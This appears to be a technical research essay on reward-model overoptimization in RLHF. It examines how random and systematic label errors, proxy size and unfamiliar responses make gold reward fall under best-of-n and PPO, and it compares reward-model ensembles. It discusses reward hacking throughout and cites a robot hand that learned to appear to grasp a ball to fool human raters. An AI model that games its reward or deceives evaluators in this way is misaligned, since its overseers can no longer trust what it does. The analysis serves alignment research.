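Bradley–Terry noise mostly mislabels pairs of responses that are close in quality, where a mistake matters little. Uniform flips also mislabel a quarter of the clearest pairs, ranking a terrible response above an excellent one. Best-of-n and PPO search for responses with extreme proxy scores, so the reliability of labels for extreme responses could matter a lot.

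Language-model judges look more like the Bradley–Terry column, with flips concentrated in a minority of comparisons. Ayyagari found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's flip rate was about 5% over all comparisons but about 40% over those where it ever changed its verdict, so roughly one comparison in eight accounted for all the flips. Yagubyan found an average flip rate of 13.6%, but the median pair's rate was only 4–6%, while 28% of pairs exceeded 20%. People probably follow the same pattern, since two nearly identical responses are harder to compare than a pair in which one ignores the question, but neither study measured human labels.

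Evidence suggests that the pattern of label errors doesn't matter much. Gao, Alon and Metzler trained a 770-million-parameter model on labels with uniform flips, with Bradley–Terry noise, and with Gaussian noise added to the gold rewards before comparing them. At equal error rates, the three did similar harm. Raising the error rate by ten points lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20–30 points when it was above 40%.

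This is a fair objection to blaming AlpacaFarm's result on its choice of uniform flips, but the experiment doesn't test overoptimization. The researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate proxy to optimize against. They also compared policies trained with the same settings and didn't track the gold reward as optimization increased. Two kinds of noise could do equal harm at moderate optimization but different amounts at n = 1,024. All three kinds of noise are also random, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of systematic label error.

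Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, argue that assuming the same flip rate for every pair is ungrounded. In their model, the annotator first chooses response A over B with the Bradley–Terry probability p, and something then reverses the choice with a probability ε that depends on the pair:

P(label favours A) = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

They predict ε from features such as response length, how improbable the text is under the language model, and the difference in estimated reward. AlpacaFarm's noisy pool is roughly the special case in which ε is 25% for every pair. If people would choose response A 95% of the time, flipping 25% of the labels cuts A's share to 72.5%. A keeps its majority at any flip rate below 50%, so enough labels would reveal the right order.

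If ε depends on the pair, it can exceed 50% for some kinds of response. Suppose annotators pick a fluent but false medical answer over a correct one 70% of the time, and make few mistakes on anything else. The overall error rate could be 5%, much lower than AlpacaFarm's, yet with more labels the proxy would only become more consistent in scoring the false answers higher. This kind of systematic label error can't be detected from the overall rate.

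Human inconsistency also seems to have a direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied PluriHarms, a dataset of 100 people's ratings of how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13 points higher on average, and inconsistency correlated at −0.65 with the average harm rating. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency isn't symmetric noise, because it goes with more permissive judgements.

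That conclusion is plausible but not the only one possible. Ratings have a floor and a ceiling, so random answers can also shift the mean in one direction. If a prompt deserves a 90, someone who picks numbers at random averages 50 and lowers the mean. In a pairwise comparison, random choices move the split towards 50–50 without changing the expected winner. The 18.6% is therefore not an error rate for preference labels, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these annotators would improve a reward model.

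Their inconsistency figures also call for caution. They count a case as inconsistent if one person's ratings of two similar prompts differ by at least 15 points, which happened in 36% of cases in PluriHarms. But four of the seven prompt pairs used differed in how harmful they should seem. For the three pairs that meant the same thing, ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. People are clearly inconsistent on such questions, but there is no simple way to convert a shift in a rating into a flipped preference.

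GPT-4's labels in AlpacaFarm are a clearer example of systematic error. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, and a fourth crowdworker did so 66% of the time. GPT-4 therefore differed from what people usually prefer about as often as a crowdworker did, or about 27% of the time. But its random error was only 8%, so its usual label must be the opposite of people's on about 22% of the pairs, again assuming equal difficulty.

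A second measurement gives nearly the same result. The majority of four GPT-4 labels disagreed with the majority of four human labels on 33% of the pairs, whereas random errors alone would produce about 19%. These measurements are rough, since the pool disagreed with people 38% of the time without flips and 35% with them, although adding flips should have raised the rate.

GPT-4, which consistently differs from people on some comparisons, would agree with human labels as often as a labeler that gave people's usual verdicts with the same number of random errors. Collecting ten times as many labels would let a proxy average out most of the random errors, but it would still learn GPT-4's verdicts on the 22% of comparisons where GPT-4 disagrees with the human labels.

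## Does overoptimization appear without injected noise in other experiments?

Yes, Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward fell under both best-of-n sampling and PPO, even though their labels contained no random errors. It also fell under PPO in a 2025 noise-free experiment with different models, while the results of a 2023 noise-free experiment were mixed. So a simulator doesn't generally need label noise to show overoptimization, and it is unclear why AlpacaFarm's did.

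### A decline with perfectly consistent labels

In Gao and colleagues' main experiments, a 1.2-billion-parameter policy generated the responses, the gold model labelled them without noise, and PPO ran without a KL penalty.

One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 12-million-parameter proxy ranked "A sponge" highest among 10 answers, and that answer has a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 answers, its top choice was one about a tornado stirring up sharp debris, with a gold score of −0.34, and this was still its top choice among 1,000. The gold model would always rank the sponge above the tornado, so the mistake came from the proxy not learning the gold model's preferences well enough, rather than from a wrong label. Results for a single question vary a lot, though, and among 30,000 answers the proxy picked one about potholes with a gold score of 0.55.

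Averages over many questions are much smoother, and Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to each method. R is the gold reward's gain over the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines the early improvement and β determines how quickly further optimization reduces it. Both depend on the proxy. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably doesn't hold very close to the starting policy.

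The formulas also give the location of the peak, which for best-of-n is d = α/(2β), where the slope α − 2βd is zero and the gain is α²/(4β). The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak. For example, if a proxy's peak came at n = 19 (2 nats), then by about n = 8,100 (8 nats) the selected responses would be no better on average than the starting policy's. The decline is more gradual under reinforcement learning, where the gain peaks at log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

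Gao and colleagues observed the decline directly. A good fit alone would prove little, because any positive β in these formulas implies an eventual decline. They also settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000.

The study has no arm with noisy labels to compare with these results. In a footnote, the researchers report that drawing labels at random instead of always preferring the higher score gave "noisier results", but they don't say whether the gold reward fell sooner or further. The 25% flip rate sometimes paired with this design comes from *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, which copied the set-up in 2023 and added the flips.

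Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, an explanation that doesn't depend on wrong labels. For instance, if longer answers were always better within the training data, the proxy could learn to reward length and keep rewarding it after extra length stopped helping.

### Weaker proxies did worse

Gao and colleagues varied the proxy's size while keeping the policy and the number of labels fixed. Larger proxies reached a higher gold reward and lost less of it to overoptimization. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted every proxy size, and only β fell as the proxies grew. Even a small drop in β changes the formula's peak substantially. With α = 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the peak from 7 nats to 20 and raise the gain there from 1.36 to 1.79.

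More training data also helped, although the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Averaged over proxy sizes, the loss was 0.686 after training once on 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes through the same 2,000, and 0.655 after training once on 8,000 different comparisons. The proxies therefore needed more distinct comparisons, not more training steps. Gao and colleagues caution that larger proxies didn't pass the 2,000-comparison threshold with much less data, which contradicts some of their other internal findings, so the threshold may be peculiar to this set-up.

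AlpacaFarm's flips could have caused a decline simply by leaving the proxy with too little information. Flipping 25% of the labels halves the average signal in each one. Precision grows with the square root of the number of labels, so it takes about four times as many to compensate, at least for pairs that are close in quality. By that rough calculation, AlpacaFarm's 10,000 noisy labels carried about as much information as 2,500 clean ones. Flipping 25% is equivalent to replacing half the labels with coin tosses, but the result is lower than the remaining 5,000 because the random labels aren't marked and can't be excluded from training. The estimate of 2,500 is only slightly above the floor of 2,000, though that floor comes from different models and may not carry over to AlpacaFarm.

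Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that proxies with the same validation loss (the loss on pairs held out of training) withstand optimization equally well, whatever mix of model size and data produced that loss. If the pattern extends to label noise, noisy labels do no more harm than a smaller proxy or training set that gives the same loss. The ensembles study gives a reason to doubt the pattern. It trained five 44-million-parameter proxies on the same clean labels with different random seeds, and the one with the highest validation loss didn't overoptimize while others with lower losses did. But the losses differed only slightly, so this doesn't rule out a relationship over a wider range.

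### Three later experiments without added noise

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, trained an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model from Llama 3. They used it to relabel 30,000 training examples and describe no added noise. Their proxy reward models had 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and the starting policy was Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model. When they ran PPO without a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then fell.

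Dai and colleagues also tested where the proxy makes mistakes. They classed a response as unsupported if it contained any token (a word or part of a word) that would be very improbable in the reward model's training data. They then paired responses from the PPO runs with the starting policy's responses to the same prompts. Over three runs, the proxy agreed with the gold model on which response was better in 72–76% of the pairs with supported responses, but only 58–62% of those with unsupported ones. The share of unsupported responses grew during training.

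This fits the explanation that Gao and colleagues favour, and it shows that a proxy can become unreliable without flipped labels. But the experiment doesn't fully isolate unfamiliarity as the cause, because the unsupported responses may also have been closer in gold reward to the responses they were paired with, which would make those pairs harder to judge regardless of familiarity.

The noise-free results in the ensembles study are less clear. Its gold model is the 7-billion-parameter reward model that AlpacaFarm trained on human labels, and its proxies learned from 46,000 pairs. Some individual proxies overoptimized under best-of-n without added noise. But when the researchers reproduced the best-of-n curves of Gao and colleagues, they flipped 25% of the labels because they found overoptimization "difficult to observe" otherwise. They note that this difficulty agrees with AlpacaFarm's ablation,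 though they could only test up to n = 12,500. Their reproduction therefore supports the general shape of the best-of-n curves, but not the finding that the decline appears clearly with clean labels.

Aouad and colleagues ran noise-free arms with a much larger gold model. Their main analysis uses the highest gold reward that each proxy reached at any n, so it doesn't show whether gold reward fell afterwards.

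| Study (noise-free arms) | Annotator | Proxy size | Training pairs | Gold measure | Strongest optimization | Did the gold reward fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | GPT-4 prompt, or pool of 13 prompted models | 7B | 10,000 | Win-rate | Best-of-1,024 and PPO for GPT-4; best-of-1,024 for the pool | No |
| Gao and colleagues | 6B reward model | 3M–3B | 90,000 in the main runs | Reward score | Best-of-60,000 and PPO | Yes, under both methods |
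| *Reward Model Ensembles* | 7B reward model | 7M–1.3B | 46,000 in the main runs | Reward score | Best-of-12,500 and PPO | For some 44M proxies under best-of-n, but hard to observe overall |
| Dai and colleagues | 8B reward model | 774M–2.7B | 30,000 | Reward score | PPO | Yes |
| Aouad and colleagues | 70B reward model | 0.6B–4B | 600–300,000 | Reward score | Best-of-8,192 | Main analysis covers only peaks |

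### What could explain AlpacaFarm's result?

The number of training pairs is the easiest difference to dismiss, because by itself it should have made a decline more likely in AlpacaFarm's clean arms. AlpacaFarm had far fewer pairs than the main experiments of Gao and colleagues, and their controlled comparison found that fewer pairs made overoptimization worse.

Proxy size is a more plausible explanation. AlpacaFarm's proxy had 7 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the largest proxy of Gao and colleagues, who found that larger proxies are less prone to overoptimization. It was also built on LLaMA, a newer model than the GPT-3 models they used. A stronger proxy might stay accurate up to n = 1,024 with clean labels but fail within that range when a quarter of the labels are wrong.

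The size of the proxy relative to the annotator is harder to assess. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4's size, but it is presumably much larger than 7 billion parameters, so AlpacaFarm's proxy was probably also much smaller than its annotator. A small difference in size doesn't always prevent overoptimization either. Dai and colleagues report that most of the existing methods they tested overoptimized across three proxy sizes, the largest of which was a third the size of the gold model. None of these studies varied the annotator's size while holding the proxy fixed, so they can't show whether the proxy's ability or its size relative to the annotator matters more.

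A larger policy probably isn't the reason. AlpacaFarm's policy had 7 billion parameters, but Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters optimized against the same proxy. They tried only those two sizes.

AlpacaFarm measured the gold reward by win-rate, which could hide a decline because, unlike an average reward score, it counts narrow and large losses equally. Suppose 55 of 100 responses beat the reference by 1 point and 45 lose by 1 point. The win-rate is 55% and the average difference is +0.1. If further optimization turns two losses into wins but widens the other 43 losses to 3 points each, the win-rate rises to 57% while the average difference falls to −0.72.

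That can't be the whole explanation, because AlpacaFarm's noisy arms also used win-rates and still showed a decline. At most, using win-rates could have hidden a mild decline in the clean arms. No study in the table compares the two measures along the same noise-free curve. The ensembles study reports win-rates based on gold scores, but only to compare finished policies with each other.

GPT-4 might also be easier to imitate than a gold reward model. If its preferences on AlpacaFarm's pairs depended mostly on a few regular features, such as detail and tone, a 7-billion-parameter proxy could learn them well enough to still predict its choices at n = 1,024. A gold reward model may be harder to predict on unusual text because it is a trained network with its own quirks there. But the proxies and the gold model of Gao and colleagues came from the same GPT-3 family, which should have made imitation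 easier, and the gold reward still fell. AlpacaFarm's pool of 13 annotators also counts against this explanation, because its labels were much less consistent than GPT-4's yet produced no decline until the researchers added flips. No study in the table changed the kind of annotator while keeping the prompts, proxy and number of labels the same.

The ensembles study casts doubt on whether these explanations are complete. It had much smaller proxies than AlpacaFarm, measured a reward score instead of a win-rate, and used a gold reward model instead of a prompted judge. If the explanations are right, each of these differences should have made a decline easier to see. The researchers also went to a higher n, but still found the noise-free decline hard to observe. They had more training pairs than AlpacaFarm, which would have made a decline harder to see, but Gao and colleagues had even more and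 still saw one.

One remaining, less obvious difference is the prompts. The ensembles study took its instructions from AlpacaFarm, while Gao and colleagues used the more varied InstructGPT prompts. If the Alpaca instructions are simpler, responses to them may contain fewer errors that a proxy could reward. This is speculative because neither study changed only the prompts. Gao and colleagues also saw similar-looking results in WebGPT, a question-answering setup, so the decline isn't unique to the InstructGPT prompts.

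AlpacaFarm's two clean arms may also have avoided overoptimization through luck in training, so their rising curves don't prove that clean labels prevent it. The ensembles study's clean proxies differed only in their random seeds, yet at least one didn't overoptimize and at least two did. If each of AlpacaFarm's clean arms used one proxy, and two in five clean proxies overoptimize, both arms would avoid a decline 36% of the time. If four in five do, that drops to 4%. Luck is a less convincing explanation for AlpacaFarm's whole pattern, because both noisy arms declined and the decline generally grew with the flip rate.

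Finally, AlpacaFarm may not have optimized hard enough. Its best-of-n runs stopped at n = 1,024, and its PPO runs on simulated labels had a small KL penalty, while Gao and colleagues and Dai and colleagues saw their PPO declines without one. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted like early stopping, because the gold reward settled sooner but followed the same path against KL divergence. A run that settles before the gold reward peaks would not show the decline. Gao and colleagues isolated the penalty's effect, but AlpacaFarm didn't repeat its GPT-4 runs without the penalty.

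In AlpacaFarm's setup, and up to the levels of optimization it tested, the win-rate fell only when the researchers flipped labels, but this does not hold in general.

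## Why would random label errors make the gold reward fall?

The most likely explanation is that random flips leave the proxy with less information, which makes its scores especially unreliable for unusual responses. Strong optimization then selects the unusual responses that the proxy overrates. Random flips don't favour any kind of response, so with unlimited labels they probably wouldn't make the gold reward fall.

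### Flips shrink the scores but keep the order

Uniform label flips at any rate below 50% still leave the better response more likely to win, but by a smaller margin. Dubois and colleagues make the same point by calling their flips "unbiased".

If flips reverse a noise-free annotator's labels with probability ε, the logistic loss for a single pair is lowest when the proxy's score difference is

log((1 − ε)/ε)

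This caps the difference at about 1.1 with 25% flips, even if one response is excellent and the other is gibberish.

The cap applies to each pair considered on its own. Suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, and all three pairs appear equally often with 25% of their labels flipped. Each pair's loss is lowest at a reward difference of 1.1, but the differences between A and B and between B and C have to add up to the one between A and C. The total loss is lowest when A is about 0.76 above B and B is about 0.76 above C, which puts A about 1.5 above C and keeps the order correct.

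Aouad and colleagues prove a related result for Bradley–Terry noise. In their setting, annotators compare every pair in a set of responses once, and the responses are ranked by their share of wins. As the set grows, the expected gold reward of the top-ranked response approaches the best in the set. The proof doesn't carry over directly to uniform flips, which keep reversing even the most lopsided comparisons. Finding the best response could then take several labels per pair, but the errors still average out.

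Shrinking the scores can't by itself make the gold reward fall. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so it picks the same responses. Under PPO, smaller score differences make a given KL penalty relatively stronger, which should keep the policy closer to its starting point.

### Flips work like a loss of data

Real training sets are finite, and flips make each label less informative. When two responses are close in quality, flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies the better response's average lead in the labels by (1 − 2ε) but barely changes the random variation. Each label therefore carries about (1 − 2ε)² as much information as a clean one, which is why the earlier estimate treated 10,000 labels with 25% flips as worth about 2,500 clean ones.

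| Flip rate | Best score difference for a noise-free pair | Information left per label | Clean labels that 10,000 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No limit | 100% | 10,000 |
| 17.5% | 1.55 | 42% | 4,225 |
| 25% | 1.10 | 25% | 2,500 |
| 35% | 0.62 | 9% | 900 |

These figures are for weak preferences. If people would choose A 95% of the time, a label with a 25% flip rate carries only about 6% as much information about the size of the preference as a clean one. The estimate of 2,500 is therefore optimistic for a dataset with many clear winners.

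If this explanation is right, a proxy trained on about 2,500 clean labels should overoptimize much like one trained on 10,000 labels with 25% flips. AlpacaFarm does not include this control, but the data-size results of Gao and colleagues are consistent with the prediction.

AlpacaFarm's ablation fits the explanation well. Its annotators' inconsistency implies random error rates of about 8% for the GPT-4 prompt and 20% for the pool of 13. By the same formula, 10,000 labels from the GPT-4 prompt carry as much information as about 7,100 noise-free labels, and 10,000 from the pool as much as about 3,600. Adding 25% flips reduces these equivalents to about 1,800 and 900. The win-rate fell only in the arms with added flips, and it fell most for the pool, whose labels had the least information left. The same number of crowdworker labels would be equivalent to about 2,100 noise-free ones.

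These are only four results, though, and any harm that grows with noise would produce the same order. The flip-rate sweep could also contradict this explanation. If the researchers flipped the pool's labels in that sweep, the 17.5% arm had the equivalent of about 1,500 noise-free labels and showed no decline. GPT-4's flipped labels were equivalent to more, about 1,800, but apparently did produce a decline.

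Having less information would make a proxy worse, but that alone doesn't explain why the gold reward would fall rather than rise more slowly.

### Evenly spread errors only slow the improvement

The earlier example of a proxy with bell-curve noise, in which the gold reward rose half as fast as the proxy reward, is one case of a general rule. Suppose the proxy reward U is the gold reward X plus an independent error Z, and both X and Z follow bell curves with mean 0. Let

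k = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The quantity X − kU has zero covariance with U, because Var(X) − k(Var(X) + Var(Z)) = 0. For variables that are jointly normal, as these are, zero covariance means independence. Knowing the proxy reward therefore says nothing about X − kU, whose average stays at 0. It follows that

average gold reward at a given proxy reward = k × proxy reward

The fraction k is always positive, so a higher proxy reward means a higher gold reward on average. This kind of shortfall is called regressional Goodhart.

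Suppose both variances are 1, so k is one half. The highest of 16 draws from a standard bell curve averages 1.77, and the highest of 1,024 averages 3.25. The proxy's standard deviation is √2, which gives these results:

| | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Best-of-1024 | 4.59 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Increasing the error variance to 4 would lower the gold rewards to 0.79 and 1.45, but the second would still be higher than the first. If label flips only added this kind of error, AlpacaFarm would have reported slower improvement and no decline.

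Gao and colleagues prove that nearly the same formula holds for small, bounded errors of any shape. They conclude that the declines they observed must have another cause, so they point to unfamiliar responses. In their fitted curves, they think regressional Goodhart explains only the part of the gap that grows in proportion to d.

### Rare, enormous errors can reverse the gains

The result changes if the errors have a heavier tail than the gold reward. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that value grows, so extreme values are rare but not negligible.

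The table below compares two kinds of independent error, both with variance 3. One follows a normal distribution, and the other follows a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed distribution. The gold reward follows a normal distribution with variance 1 in both cases.

| Proxy reward | Average gold reward, bell-curve error | Average gold reward, heavy-tailed error |
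|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.41 |

If the errors follow a bell curve, a proxy reward of 10 most likely comes from a very good response with a large error in its favour. If the errors are heavy-tailed, it more likely comes from a fairly ordinary response with an enormous error, and more extreme scores are weaker evidence of quality.

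*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. If the error is independent of the gold reward and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the gold reward's, the average gold reward of responses above a proxy threshold returns to the starting policy's average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and the gold reward has no upper limit, the average gold reward instead grows without limit.

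They also show that a KL penalty can fail to prevent this. If a policy puts a small probability c/t on outputs with proxy rewards above t, its average proxy reward rises by about c. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is at most about (c/t) × log(1/s), where s is the starting policy's own chance of exceeding t. For heavy-tailed rewards, log(1/s) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence is close to zero when t is high enough. The policy can therefore get a large proxy reward from very rare, extremely overrated outputs while behaving normally the rest of the time.

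The evidence suggests that real reward models don't behave this way. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models of the time, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve. Scores from the larger reward model for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for strings that this model would overrate. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence, and doing so would raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

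These tests measured the reward models' scores rather than their errors, and a search can miss something. The researchers also didn't compare models trained on clean labels with models trained on flipped ones, so they didn't test whether flips make the tails heavier. Flips seem unlikely to do this directly, because one flipped label is a bounded mistake, and averages of many independent bounded mistakes have light tails. But a neural network could still amplify a few mistakes when it scores text unlike its training data.

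### Larger errors on unfamiliar responses are enough

The gold reward can fall without heavy-tailed errors if the size of the error depends on the response. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors related to quality explain why Gao and colleagues saw a decline even though reward models appear to have light tails.

The paper gives an example in which the gold reward follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exactly right for responses with gold rewards below −1 or above 1, but responses in between get a normally distributed error with mean 0 and variance 4. The proxy is therefore right on average at every level of quality. Yet as the proxy reward rises from 2 to 4, the average gold reward falls from about 0.87 to 0.29, because most responses with a proxy reward of 4 are mediocre ones with a large error. The paper gives 0 as the limit at very high proxy rewards. The limit should be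 1, since the best of these mediocre responses need the smallest error to reach a high proxy reward, but the example still works because the gold reward falls and never grows without limit.

A similar toy model shows how label flips could produce AlpacaFarm's results. Suppose 99% of responses are familiar to the proxy. It scores these perfectly, and their gold rewards follow a standard bell curve. The other 1% are unfamiliar and always have a gold reward of 0, the average. Their proxy scores are pure error, with a mean of 0 and, when the labels are clean, a standard deviation of 1.5. Flipping 25% of the labels leaves a quarter of the information, which doubles the standard deviation to 3.

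| Responses drawn (n) | Gold reward, clean labels | Gold reward, 25% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.73 | 1.69 |
| 64 | 2.25 | 2.04 |
| 256 | 2.61 | 1.83 |
| 1,024 | 2.75 | 0.81 |

A familiar response has about a 1 in 32,000 chance of scoring above 4. With flipped labels, an unfamiliar response has about a 1 in 11 chance, so nearly all scores above 4 come from unfamiliar responses, even though these are rare. At n = 16, the batch seldom contains a score that high, so the flips hardly matter.

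The clean column also turns down eventually, reaching about 2.03 at n = 16,384, so overoptimization occurs in this model even without flips. Flips make it start at a smaller n, within the tested range instead of beyond it. That would explain why AlpacaFarm's curves for clean labels rise up to n = 1,024, while Gao and colleagues saw declines without any noise.

The values of 1% and 1.5 are arbitrary, and different ones would move the peak. The model also leaves out the errors that flipped labels would add to the scores of familiar responses, and it assumes that the training labels affect the proxy's scores for unfamiliar ones. If those scores come entirely from quirks of the pretrained network, cleaner labels won't make them more accurate.

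The noise-free experiment by Dai and colleagues supports part of this explanation, since their proxy was less accurate on unfamiliar responses. But they didn't repeat the measurement with flipped labels, and AlpacaFarm didn't measure the proxy's errors separately for familiar and unfamiliar responses. It is therefore plausible that flipped labels cause errors mostly on unfamiliar responses, but these studies didn't test this.

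### Training can turn one flip into a large error

The way researchers train proxies could make these errors larger. Suppose the training data contain 100 comparisons between polite and rude replies, and flips have reversed 25 of them. The other 75 labels keep the score difference near 1.1. Suppose the data also contain a single comparison involving a reply written as a poem, and a flip reversed its label. No other label contradicts it, and no finite score difference minimizes the logistic loss for a pair with a single label, so every pass over the data pushes the proxy further towards the wrong answer.

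A proxy generalizes across similar responses, so it rarely fits a comparison in complete isolation, but it comes closer to doing so when there are fewer similar examples. Its most extreme scores can then occur where it has the least data, and with 25% of labels flipped, about a quarter of those scores will be in the wrong direction.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) proposes a remedy based on this reasoning. After each pass over the data, the method adjusts every label using the proxy's estimate of the probability that the response should win. The adjusted labels reflect the evidence for common comparisons, because the proxy has learned a lot about them. It has changed little on rare comparisons since training began, so their labels become less certain and stop driving the two responses' scores further apart.

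It isn't clear how much repeated training matters in practice. Making four passes through 2,000 clean comparisons didn't change the gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiment. But this is a weak test, because those proxies barely beat guessing and there were no flipped labels to memorize. A stronger test would vary the number of passes over a larger dataset with flipped labels.

### A proxy that allowed for its uncertainty would avoid the decline

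Noise and scarce data don't make a decline inevitable. Aouad and colleagues consider a proxy that gives each response its posterior mean, which is the average gold reward the response could be expected to have given all the labels:

r̂(i) = E[Rᵢ | labels]

A policy selects a response J using only the labels and the available options. If those options carry no extra information about the rewards, then the response's expected gold reward given what the policy knows is just its proxy score. Averaging over everything the policy might select gives

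E[R_J] = E[r̂(J)]

The average gap between the proxy and gold rewards is zero no matter how strongly the policy optimizes, so the gold reward can't fall on average while the proxy reward rises.

Aouad and colleagues use this result for noise-free labels and Bradley–Terry noise. The argument doesn't depend on how the labels arose, so it also covers uniform flips, as long as the proxy accounts for them correctly. More noise moves the posterior means closer to the overall average. The policy's predicted and actual improvements are then smaller, but the policy doesn't get worse.

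In the toy model with flips, the posterior mean for every unfamiliar response would be 0. Best-of-1024 would then select the best familiar response despite the inflated scores of unfamiliar ones, and the gold reward would be about 3.2 instead of 0.81. With the heavy-tailed errors described earlier, a raw score of 10 would become a posterior mean of 0.41, lower than the 0.97 for a raw score of 4.

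An ordinary proxy is trained with a logistic loss, which yields a single best-fitting score and doesn't automatically lower it when there is little evidence. So a fuller explanation of the decline is that label flips make the proxy's scores more uncertain and training doesn't account for that uncertainty.

This result is more useful for understanding the failure than for preventing it. Computing exact posterior means for a large language model isn't practical, and the guarantee holds only if the gold rewards and the labelling errors are both described correctly. A proxy fitted as if the labels were clean will be overconfident when 25% of them are flipped. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible worlds and datasets, so a particular dataset can still be misleading.

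### Systematic errors don't average out

More labels solve the problem of random flips but not systematic label error, such as the earlier case of annotators who choose a fluent but false answer 70% of the time. These are the chances of reaching the wrong verdict by majority vote on such a pair, and on one with 25% random flips:

| Labels collected | Random flips at 25% | Systematic error at 70% |
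|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 70% |
| 9 | 5% | 90% |

The posterior-mean result doesn't help with systematic error either, unless the model of the labels includes the annotators' bias. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained from human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. More judgements from people fooled in the same way wouldn't have corrected it.

People who debate AI risk online disagree about how much this matters. Optimists point out that neural networks can learn to recognize handwritten digits even with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, provided the correct label is slightly more common than any wrong one. This holds even when the wrong labels favour easily confused digits, so biased human judgements may make a model only slightly worse.

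Critics reply that the correct label was always at least as common as any other in these experiments. When the most common wrong label became as common as the correct one, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%. Human bias is most dangerous when most people choose the wrong answer, and in those cases a model that learns its labels well will learn the mistake.

The critics are right that the result doesn't show that majority errors are harmless. But their explanation is incomplete. If only the most common label mattered, accuracy should have stayed flat while the correct label had a clear majority, yet it fell somewhat. That drop is what one would expect if random noise also reduces the information in a finite dataset. Neither side's evidence settles the question about overoptimization, because these experiments measured accuracy on ordinary images and didn't search for images that the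 network would misclassify.

Systematic error is also a poor explanation for the decline AlpacaFarm measured with human judges. Crowdworkers both labelled the training pairs and judged the finished policies, so any bias they share counts as quality, as in the GPT-4 arm. Their approval fell because the proxy stopped predicting what they liked. A shared bias alone would not cause that, but random errors, too few labels or unfamiliar responses could.

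## Do conclusions about ensembles and other mitigations depend on the noise level?

The measured benefit of a mitigation depends on the noise level, but the ranking of methods mostly doesn't, at least in the few comparisons that researchers have repeated at more than one flip rate. The kind of noise is a bigger concern. Random flips make the members of an ensemble disagree, and the more cautious ensembles penalize disagreement. A simulator with random flips therefore probably makes those ensembles look better than one with systematic label errors would.

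### Ensembles with 0%, 25% and 35% flips

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues ran most of their experiments both with and without flipped labels. Their policy has 1.4 billion parameters, and their proxies are much smaller than the 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each ensemble has five proxies, trained for five passes over the same labelled pairs. They differ only in their random seed, which sets the order of the data and the starting values of the output layer.

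The researchers combined the members' scores in three ways:

mean: R = average of R₁, …, R₅

worst-case: R = lowest of R₁, …, R₅

uncertainty-weighted: R = average − λ × variance of R₁, …, R₅

Suppose all five members give response A a score of 2, and they give response B scores of 6, 3, 1, 1 and 1. The mean objective picks B, by 2.4 to 2. The worst-case objective picks A, by 2 to 1. B's variance is 3.84, so with λ = 0.5 its uncertainty-weighted score is only 0.48, and that objective also picks A. But if all five members gave B a 6, all three objectives would pick B, however bad it was.

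Under best-of-n with clean labels and 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles ended with a gold reward up to about 30% higher than the average for single proxies, and none of the three ensemble objectives overoptimized. With 25% of the labels flipped, the improvement rose to about 75%, and of the three, only the mean ensemble overoptimized.

The jump from 30% to 75% probably exaggerates how much more useful ensembles become. Coste and colleagues compared the methods at n = 12,500, the end of the curve, where a single proxy that has passed its peak looks especially bad. A developer who stopped near the peak would gain less by switching to an ensemble. Percentage improvements are also larger when the baseline reward is close to zero, and the zero point is arbitrary. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 is a 75% improvement, but after adding 1 to every reward it would be 21%.

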